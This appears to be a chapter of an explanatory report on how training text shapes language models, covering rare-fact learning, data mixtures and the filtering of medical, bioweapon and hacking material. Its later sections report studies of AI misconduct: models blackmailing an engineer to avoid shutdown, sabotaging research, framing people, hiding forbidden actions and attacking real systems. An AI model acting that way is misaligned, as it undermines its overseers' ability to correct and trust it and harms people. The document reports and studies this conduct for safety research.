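where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With η = 0.01 and 100 common examples in between, e^(−2) is about 0.14, so 86% of the gain has gone by the time the next rare example comes.

A wider network has room for other features besides those of the common tasks. Once it does the common tasks well, little error remains on them, so further examples of them barely change its parameters. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined effect of the common tasks on the parameters is at most a constant times the square root of the remaining error on those tasks. The network can then retain what it learned from one rare example until the next, and the gains add up.

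The spacing of examples should therefore matter as well as their number. To test this, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, which left the overall frequency unchanged. Narrow networks learned the task only briefly after each batch, while wide ones kept most of what they had learned.

### Invented tasks in real training text

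Because a network that compresses lists of numbers is very different from a language model, Huang and colleagues trained five Olmo models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted examples of tasks that don't occur in it. They picked 100 random tokens, gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99, and wrote examples of three tokens. In the comparison task, the third token shows whether the first token's number is lower than the second's. In "resort zebrafish pony", "pony" stands for true, so the number for "resort" is lower than the number for "zebrafish". In the addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the other two, with any hundreds dropped. The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the other half, so a model could not pass just by memorising the examples.

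The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. A batch in the comparison experiments is about 4 million tokens. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models with the same loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the comparison task, whatever their size. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, while the larger ones kept improving. On the addition task, only the larger models learned to handle unseen pairs, and only when the examples were fairly frequent.

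Mayilvahanan and colleagues linked equal loss to equal test results, but this link evidently doesn't extend to rare tasks, where a larger model can do better than a smaller one with the same general loss.

Spacing mattered here too. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches left the models with a higher loss on the task than inserting one example in every batch. To look for interference directly, the researchers measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with updates from the comparison task in the neurons most involved in that task, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction and 0 means unrelated. In the model with 20 million parameters, alignment averaged 0.10 but varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing these neurons at random. In the model with 1 billion parameters, alignment averaged close to zero.

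The Olmo runs support the general account of competition and forgetting, but they don't test the utility rule, because nobody can list all the features in ordinary text and their strengths. The runs also include no models larger than 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues accept that larger models have other advantages, such as learning more from each example.

### Raising a subject's share

Developers may be able to make a subject learnable by increasing its share of the training mixture. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, using biographies of 1.28 million invented people, each with five facts such as a birth city and an employer. They mixed the biographies with educational web pages and trained models with 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. The models recalled almost none of the facts when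 biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but 80% of them when the share was 40%.

Even with longer training, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from a smaller set of biographies. It had seen each one about 3,000 times, and biographies made up 20% of its training data. Gu and colleagues explain this much as Huang and colleagues do: a model with limited capacity lowers its loss most by using that capacity for web text, until the biographies are frequent enough that learning them lowers the loss more. They predict that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of the model's size. In their experiments the power was about 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare.

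Raising a subject's share of the training mixture leaves less room for other text. With biographies at 30% of the mixture, the 410-million-parameter model scored about 2 points lower on average on general tests and had still learned almost no biographies. Gu and colleagues found that it was more efficient to repeat each fact more often without raising the biographies' share. Removing 44% of the biographies and repeating the rest more often raised accuracy from near zero to 40%, but removing only 37.5% left it near zero. They also added short lines with only a name, a birth date and an occupation to real Wikipedia biographies, which they kept at 10% of the mixture. The best version increased the number of facts learned about twentyfold.

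Developers of full-size models do something similar. Ettinger and colleagues gave science and technology pages a larger share of Olmo 3's web text and repeated the best pages within each subject up to seven times. They chose the shares using tiny test models, by a method that *Olmix* (2026) describes in more detail. Gu's thresholds are a reason for caution about this method, because a small test model may learn nothing from a subject at a share that would be ample for the full-size model. The subject's text would then look worthless.

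### Rare facts and rare skills

A model can't infer an obscure person's birthplace from the birthplaces of other people, so its training text has to state the fact, usually more than once. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, inserted invented biographies into web text and trained models with about 40 million parameters. The models rarely learned facts that they had seen eight times or fewer, and most of the learning happened between about 10 and 100 exposures. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters improved quickly on multiple-choice questions about invented facts up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Gu's small model still failed after 3,000 exposures. Under the threshold account, this spread is expected because the studies used different models, data mixtures and tests.

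Average loss is a poor measure of how well a model learns rare facts. Lu and Zhang also trained models with a 4-bit number format instead of the usual 16-bit format. These models' loss on web text was only about 2% higher, but they needed 1.5 times as many exposures to learn a fact.

Larger models need less repetition. *LUMOS* (2026) tested models on people, places and other things named only once in their training corpus. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 54% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and one with 32 billion answered 68% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 16 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references.

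In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend from BLOOM and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts found in Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested whether models could supply a fact from a Wikipedia article when given the passage leading up to it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts. But without written reasoning, they couldn't reliably recall 25–33% of the facts when questions were reworded or reversed, such as asking for the band that first played at a given club instead of the club where a given band first played. Recall failed most often for less popular facts. Across the models tested, written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly.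 A fact in an unpopular Wikipedia article may still appear many times in a training corpus, so these results provide little evidence about facts that appear only once on an obscure page.

A rare skill is different, because a model may be able to build it from common parts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents influenced a model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for 30% with a 35-billion-parameter one. The answer to a mathematical question almost never did, even when it was present elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question usually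 influenced the answers to others of the same type. For questions about the slope of a line, the most influential documents often contained a formula or code for calculating slopes. A model can use such a document to calculate the slope between points that nobody has written about.

A procedure must still appear often enough to be learned. Gu and colleagues took a mathematical corpus and replaced every document that mentioned "slope" with uniform worked examples. They found that small models learned to calculate slopes only when the corpus made up more than a certain share of the training mixture.

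The utility formula shows why shared features help. Huang's 32 tasks have no features in common, but if two tasks did share a feature, its utility would be the sum of what it contributes to each. Suppose the rare task's first feature were the same as the common task's second in the mixture with shares of 95% and 5%. Its utility would be 0.95 × 1/4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.29, which ranks second instead of fifth, so a network of width 2 would learn it. The network would still need some examples of the rare task to learn how to use the feature. A task with no examples has a share of zero, so anything a model can do on it must come from features learned for other tasks.

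## Removing a subject from the training text

If a model learns only what its text contains, deleting a subject from the text should also delete it from the model. Kandpal and colleagues tested this on a small scale by removing the documents relevant to a sample of factual questions, and the model's answers to those questions became much worse. Newer experiments remove a whole subject, such as medicine. They are the most direct test of the coverage claim, and they also interest developers who don't want models to help people build weapons or attack computers.

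The result of removing a subject is easier to interpret when an ability disappears than when it survives. An ability disappears because the model could not derive it from the rest of the text. If the ability survives, the model may have derived it, or may have learned it from relevant text that the filter missed, since every filter misses some.

### Medicine

The most detailed experiment is in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with and without the medical text. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects, because models this small have too little dangerous ability to measure. They counted symptoms, treatments, physiology and viruses as medical, but not psychology, childcare or public health. Because they wanted to keep biology, the experiment was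 a good test of whether a filter can separate two neighbouring subjects.

Deleting whole documents is a poor way to remove a subject. Only about 23% of the pages contained no medical tokens. The document classifier marked 18% of pages as medical, but the researchers labeled only half of the tokens on those pages as medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of unrelated text and still leaves medical fragments on the pages it keeps. A model can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

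They therefore also built a filter that judges each token separately:

1. They ran sample documents through Gemma 2, an existing model with 9 billion parameters, and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Other language models described the features and identified the medical ones, of which 600 had reliable descriptions.
2. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. A token next to a medical one needed to activate only one, and only weakly, so that the label covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
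3. Labelling the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. It reads the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.

The researchers then filtered the medical tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training ignores how well it predicts them. With removal, training ignores these predictions too, and a blank marker replaces each medical token so the model never sees it. Removal leaves gaps in the text, but with masking, the ordinary words around a medical term can reveal something about its meaning.

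At 1.8 billion parameters, all the filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam, although document filtering left scores slightly higher on the American one. Scores in other sciences and the humanities did not fall, except that token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the strictness of both kinds of filter. When both reduced performance in medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced performance in biology less.

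The researchers also trained the largest models to chat and asked them common health questions. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers to a tenth or less. The answers below were selected at random and shortened.

| Training text | How do adults usually get botulism? | How does a cold differ from Covid? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | From food contaminated with the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* | A cold starts with a sore throat and a runny nose |
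| Medical documents deleted | From food poisoning, for example with *Salmonella* | A cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F |
| Medical tokens masked | From bullying, peer pressure and social media | Both occur at temperatures below 0°C |
| Medical tokens removed | From cell division | A cold is a lack of heat |

The filtered models could still write about "cold", but only in the sense used in the remaining text. Although they had lost the medical facts, they were still able to write confident explanations.

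Filtered models could still recognise medical text as medical. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity separated medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. But in the token-filtered models, the classifier had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which takes no knowledge of medicine.

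### Why the effect grew with size

To measure a filter's strength, Rathi and Radford estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model with token removal, it was less than 1/7,000 of what the filtered model had used. For document filtering, it was about 1/30.

The number is so large partly because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. For instance, if loss followed a power law in computing power with an exponent of −0.05, using 7,000 times as much would lower the loss by only 36%.

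The figure is also less certain than it looks, because it presumably depends on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the comparison. The researchers increased training text in proportion to model size, so computing power grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's computing power would therefore have about 1.8 billion/√7,000, or 22 million, parameters, but the smallest model in the comparison had 61 million. The figure for document filtering doesn't have this problem.

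Both kinds of filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. Suppose the medical loss of unfiltered models follows a × C^(−α), where C is the computing power, and that of filtered models follows b × C^(−β). The slowdown for a filtered model trained with computing power C is then

(b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

If β equals α, the slowdown is the same at every size. If β is smaller, meaning that filtered models improve more slowly, the slowdown grows with C. For example, if β is half of α, 100 times as much computing power would make the slowdown ten times as large. Rathi and Radford found that loss on medical text fell more slowly in the filtered models.

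They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that a filtered model improves with size on only part of a medical article. It gets better at predicting the ordinary English, statistics and biology, but it can't improve in the same way on the medical facts, because its training text no longer contains them. An unfiltered model improves on both. Many medical facts are also rare, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models learn rarer patterns, so filtering deprives a larger model of more medical knowledge.

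The trend may not continue. If larger models learn from rarer examples, a very large one might learn a good deal from the few passages that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility, and their largest model is tiny by current standards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

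Medical text that the classifier misses matters in small models. When Rathi and Radford switched some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it began at the start. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more strictly, which removes nearly all of the medical text but also a lot of other text. Losing that other text harms larger models less because they need fewer examples to learn the remaining subjects, but strict filtering still made them somewhat worse at everything.

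### Weapons-related text

In two experiments from August 2025, researchers removed whole documents on subjects that developers worry about. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool to give it as many documents as the unfiltered one, so a smaller corpus can't explain the result.

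Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of a third:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Tests of general knowledge, ordinary science, prose and code showed no significant drop. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some filter settings and falling at others. The drop on the weapons questions exceeded the stated 0.4-point margin of error, but the unfiltered model had scored only slightly better than guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. The filtered model kept two-thirds of that small advantage over guessing.

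Chen and colleagues first tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. The most accurate was a large model that followed written instructions about what to flag. But when they used a classifier of this type to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without a filter. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. A classifier that scores well at recognising a subject may therefore fail to remove it from the model.

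The other experiment removed more of the targeted knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second classifier to restore harmless documents in the final stage and removed 4.96% there. The filtered models repeated a small part of their text so that they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model.

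The standard test of what the models had lost offers four possible answers to each question, but always picking the longest one gives a score of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version that doesn't present the options together. Instead, they compute the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusted for length, and count the most probable one as its choice.

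On this harder version, the filtered models scored at chance level. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found no decline in unrelated abilities. They tested the models on subjects outside biology, everyday physical situations, and predicting the last word of a passage, which depends on following the whole passage.

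The researchers also added deliberately false text about biological threats. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and models trained on the false text often scored higher on the multiple-choice test. The researchers suspect that it made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at spotting likely answers. Multiple-choice scores can evidently rise even when the text contains no correct facts, which is a reason to give more weight to the harder test.

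The two studies used different models, filters and tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. The strictness of the filters probably explains part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues removed many harmless documents to avoid missing relevant ones, while Chen and colleagues chose a setting that kept ordinary scientific text.

Casper and colleagues conclude from a wider set of studies that filtering seems to work for entire fields of science or engineering, but not for narrower scientific topics. One reason may be that removing a narrow topic leaves the rest of the field in the corpus, and a model can infer much of the topic from it. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell whether filtering failed because of the subject or because of the filter.

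### Hacking and ordinary programming

Some harmful abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. Finding a flaw in a program to attack it takes much the same skills as finding it to fix it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it launched in its own apps in October 2026 and planned to let anyone download by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed security-related material from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming.

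*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test Moonshot used to measure the effect. The model receives a program's source code, a working copy of the program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then has three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its choosing. The programs include the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
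| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without security-related material | 81.0% |
| Similar version trained with that material | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still made 83% of the improvement over K3 that the other version made. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports these figures.

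This isn't a clean test of the coverage claim, because Moonshot didn't train the new model from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, and Maier says the removal took place during midtraining and reinforcement learning. Any security text in K3's original pretraining corpus would therefore still have influenced K3.1 Pro. But that text can't explain the improvement by itself, because K3 was trained on it too and solved only a third of the tasks.

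The improvement must have come from the additional training, either from security material that Moonshot missed or from material on other subjects. The second explanation is plausible because K3.1 Pro practised programming on a large scale, and an agent that has learned to read unfamiliar code, run it, examine the errors and try again has most of the skills the hacking test requires. Specialised material would then help mainly with tasks that need more than these skills. We can't tell from Moonshot's figures how much each kind of material contributed.

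### What the remaining text can supply

The experiments on medicine and biology mostly tested facts, while the hacking test required a skill. The difference matters because many facts are arbitrary and can't be inferred from other text. Suppose a corpus never mentions where a certain woman was born, and the rest of the text leaves 1,000 towns equally likely. The best possible prediction gives each town a probability of 1/1,000, so the expected loss on the answer is ln 1,000, or 6.9. A larger model or a better architecture can't lower it. If her name suggests that she is Italian and only 100 of the towns are in Italy, the loss falls to ln 100, or 4.6, but the model still needs more information from the text to identify the town.

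A model can fill in a missing example of a rule, because the other examples carry information about it. If a builder deleted every occurrence of "walked", a model could still form the word from "walk" by following the thousands of other English verbs that add "-ed". The model would probably produce "goed" if the builder deleted every occurrence of "went", because nothing in the remaining verbs would connect "went" with "go".

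The same reasoning applies to rare constructions. In "a mere three days", the singular "a" goes with a plural noun, which is unusual in English. But "a few days" and "a hundred days" also pair "a" with a plural noun, so a model might learn the construction from them even if every phrase like "a mere three days" were deleted.

Models can sometimes fill gaps of this kind. In Huang and colleagues' addition task, the training text left out half of the answers, but the rule could still be learned from the rest, and larger models learned to add the missing pairs. Smaller models trained on the same text failed, so the effect of a deletion depends on the model as well as on the text.

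A model can still learn a deleted fact if other passages imply it. Suppose a filter removes every page that gives the year a bridge opened. One remaining page might say that the bridge opened in a certain mayor's first year, and another might list the city's mayors with their dates in office. A filter that judges pages one at a time would keep both, because neither gives the year the bridge opened. Casper and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that models have a surprising ability to infer more general knowledge from such pieces of information in their training text. They leave open whether a model could in practice gain a dangerous ability from text that a filter had passed as harmless.

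Medicine requires both facts and reasoning. A model that has read nothing about botulism has almost no way to work out which bacterium causes it. Calculating a dose from a patient's weight takes only multiplication, once the model knows the amount per kilogram. The exams that Rathi and Radford used depend heavily on facts, so they can't show how much medical reasoning a model can still learn from the filtered text.

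O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize a similar distinction between precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, and general tendencies such as toxicity, which do not. If they are right, a filter works best when the unwanted knowledge is in text that a builder can identify and do without. To remove hacking ability more completely, Moonshot might have had to delete much of the ordinary programming material it had deliberately kept.

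## Attitudes and conduct learned from text

Facts about botulism are concentrated in a small part of a corpus, so a filter can find most of them. The source of a model's politeness, political leaning or willingness to deceive is harder to locate, because almost any text shows how a person or character behaves. Developers still want to know whether curation can change such tendencies, since they can't test a model in every situation where it will be used.

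### How a model acquires a character

A base model has no fixed manner. As Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains, it learns to imitate whoever seems to have written the text it is given, because identifying the author makes the next words easier to predict. The article's writer gave 143 words of a colleague's new piece to the base version of Llama 3.1. The piece was too recent to be in the model's training text, but the model named the colleague correctly.

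Post-training makes the model play one character most of the time, usually a friendly assistant, but the model can still play others. In February 2024, users found that a question addressing Microsoft's Copilot as "SupremacyAGI" could make it threaten them and order them to kneel.

A simplified formula for the probability that a model takes some action is

P(action) = P(c₁) × P(action | c₁) + P(c₂) × P(action | c₂) + …

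where c₁, c₂ and so on are the characters that would fit the prompt. Suppose a prompt puts an AI in charge of a company's email and reveals that an engineer plans to shut it down. The model gives a probability of 0.7 to a dutiful assistant who never resorts to blackmail, and 0.3 to a rogue computer from a thriller who does so 60% of the time. The probability of blackmail is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. Training can lower it by making the rogue computer less likely to appear or by changing how AI characters behave. Real models don't contain a neat list of characters, so this is only a rough picture.

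### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to behave like the AI systems in their training text. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first version was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI or about sinister non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and repeated other text to fill the gap. The last two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AIs facing a high-stakes choice behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

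The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the AI's own. The researchers drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources, and wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The figures below are the percentages of questions on which each base model picked the bad action.

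| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of good examples had a much larger effect than removing 9% of the documents. The improvement extended to the textbook questions. However, one language model wrote all the questions, so the good answers in both sets may have had a similar style.

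The evidence that bad examples corrupt a model is weaker. Picking at random would give 50%, so the versions that scored 45% and 51% had little overall preference for either action. The extra bad examples also made no difference on the textbook questions. Still, the improvement from filtering suggests that ordinary writing about AI has some harmful effect.

All four versions then went through the same post-training, which included examples of safe behaviour. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with ordinary text still picked the bad action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the version with good examples. Adding good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

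Developers may not need to add the good examples from the start. After post-training, models made bad choices 13.2% of the time when Tice and colleagues had spread the good examples through all of training, and 15.2% when they had added them only in the last 1%, which took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. But they trained each version only once and did not use reinforcement learning, which the leading developers now rely on heavily. The models also only had to pick between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

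### Examples and reasons

In fictional tests, Claude 4 and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, but in these tests it was using software tools on its own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, concludes that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and continued the prompt as if it were a dramatic story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which would be expected if the name helps to elicit the trained assistant's behavior.

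The researchers first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this helped only a little. They then had the model write new responses under instructions to think carefully about ethics, and trained it on those responses with the instructions removed. Finally, they wrote conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. The table shows average rates of misbehaviour on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

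| Additional training text | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI behaved well in all of these examples, so the differences must come from something else in the text. Kutasov and colleagues believe that explaining why an action is right teaches more than showing the action. As the last step in preparing the advice, however, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. Rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways besides their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of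 giving reasons.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but did not improve results in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. The model trained on advice did best in the audit, even though its training text was the least similar to the tests.

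Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. None of the stories were specifically about blackmail, yet the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit remained after reinforcement learning. These results support the main finding of Tice and colleagues, and they come from a much more capable model. But the model answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, so it had evidently learned about the character without fully adopting it.

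Later experience at Anthropic has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every Claude model released from Opus 4.5 onwards, so those methods evidently weren't enough.

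Lindsey's statement is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which the most direct training also failed to generalise. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests covered only some kinds of misconduct and that their methods might not stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

A model trained on almost no text about AI would make it easier to separate the influence of such text from other causes. Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1931 that comes close, although stories about rebellious robots already existed by then. If the same fine-tuning produced the same bad behavior in this model as in a modern one, modern writing about AI could not be the main cause.

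### Deleting the documents behind a behaviour

If a model learns an unwanted habit during fine-tuning, developers could try to find the responsible documents, delete them and train again. Rosser and Lee tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. They studied seven habits that changed during fine-tuning, including using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests.

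For each habit, the researchers ranked every document by how much it seemed to contribute. They used several methods:

- A language model read and scored the document.
- A probe, a simple classifier, looked for signs of the habit in the model's internal activity as it processed the document.
- Another method compared how fine-tuning had changed the model's internal activity on the document and on questions that bring out the habit.
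- An influence calculation called EK-FAC estimated from the model's gradients, the parameter changes that each document calls for, how much the document had affected the habit.

Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10% or 25% of documents and fine-tuned the model again. For most habits, deleting the top 10% worked no better than deleting 10% at random, and deleting the top 25% helped little more. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Even removing all the bold markers from the training text did not reduce the share of answers with bold type.

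The ranking methods did have some use in a separate test. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For each method, the researchers then deleted the 6,000 examples it selected and trained again.

| Method of choosing what to delete | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
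|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal activity | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0% |

The judge succeeded because the harmful examples formed a distinct group that it could recognise almost perfectly. But removing half of them at random left about three-quarters of the bad behaviour, so a filter that misses many examples may do little to reduce it.

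The ordinary habits may not come from any such group of documents. Suppose that 50 of the 25,000 documents teach a habit. A good ranking would place them all in the top 2,500, and deleting those would remove the cause. If instead all 25,000 contribute equally, deleting any 2,500 removes only a tenth of the influence, and no ranking can do better than chance. Each document might make the habit only slightly more likely, through its tone or the way it organises an answer, and a reader would not recognise the habit in it.

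Rosser and Lee think it more likely that Olmo 3 learned these habits together, as parts of an assistant character, from the many assistant-style conversations in its midtraining data. Almost any fine-tuning could then bring out the whole character. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on programming problems, it still presented both sides of questions and leaned liberal. When they started with a version from before midtraining, deletion worked somewhat better, especially for the remark about feelings. On this account, the habits still come from text, but from text used earlier in training, which the deletions didn't affect.

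Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Deleting the documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest reduced refusals. Training on programming examples alone did not produce refusals, but adding the top-ranked quarter of documents to those examples did. Refusal apparently depended on particular examples that a filter could find.

These results come from fine-tuning on about 1% of the original data. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers were usable as an assistant's replies, compared with 98% for the published model. A habit that depends on being a competent assistant is hard to measure in such a model, so the experiment may have missed smaller effects of deletion.

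### When bad text helps

Removing bad examples from pretraining can also make a model harder to correct later. Tice and colleagues cite 2025 research, led by a different Li, which found that including some toxic text in pretraining helped models represent toxicity and ultimately made them safer. A likely reason is that post-training can suppress a tendency more precisely if the model already distinguishes it from everything else. A model that has rarely seen abuse may not separate it clearly from blunt criticism or dialect. Filters against toxic text may therefore make post-training less precise, in addition to excluding some groups' writing.

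Tice and colleagues saw a similar pattern. After post-training, the version trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the version trained on ordinary text. But it did worse than the version trained on good examples, and adding bad examples later sometimes left the model worse even after post-training. The good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so they showed what misconduct looks like without encouraging it.

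### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these methods assume that someone can tell from a document what it might teach, but Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that this isn't always possible. In one experiment, they induced a love of owls in a model, had it write sequences of numbers that did not mention owls, and trained another copy of the same model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, according to Hughes (2026), in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. Misaligned behaviour could spread in a similar way.

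A toy model shows how this can happen. It has two parameters, p and q, both starting at zero. Its answer to a number question is p + 2q, and its preference for owls is p. Training a "teacher" copy to prefer owls raises p to 1, which also changes its answer to the number question from 0 to 1. A "student" copy of the original model is then trained to give the teacher's answer, with each parameter adjusted in proportion to its effect on the answer. The student ends with p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, since 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1. Its preference for owls has risen from 0 to 0.2, although it was trained only on the number question.

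This works because teacher and student use the same parameters for the same purposes. If the student's liking for owls were 2p − q instead, the same training would leave it at 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. In the original experiments with language models, the effect likewise depended on the two models sharing a base model. It should therefore matter most when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model.

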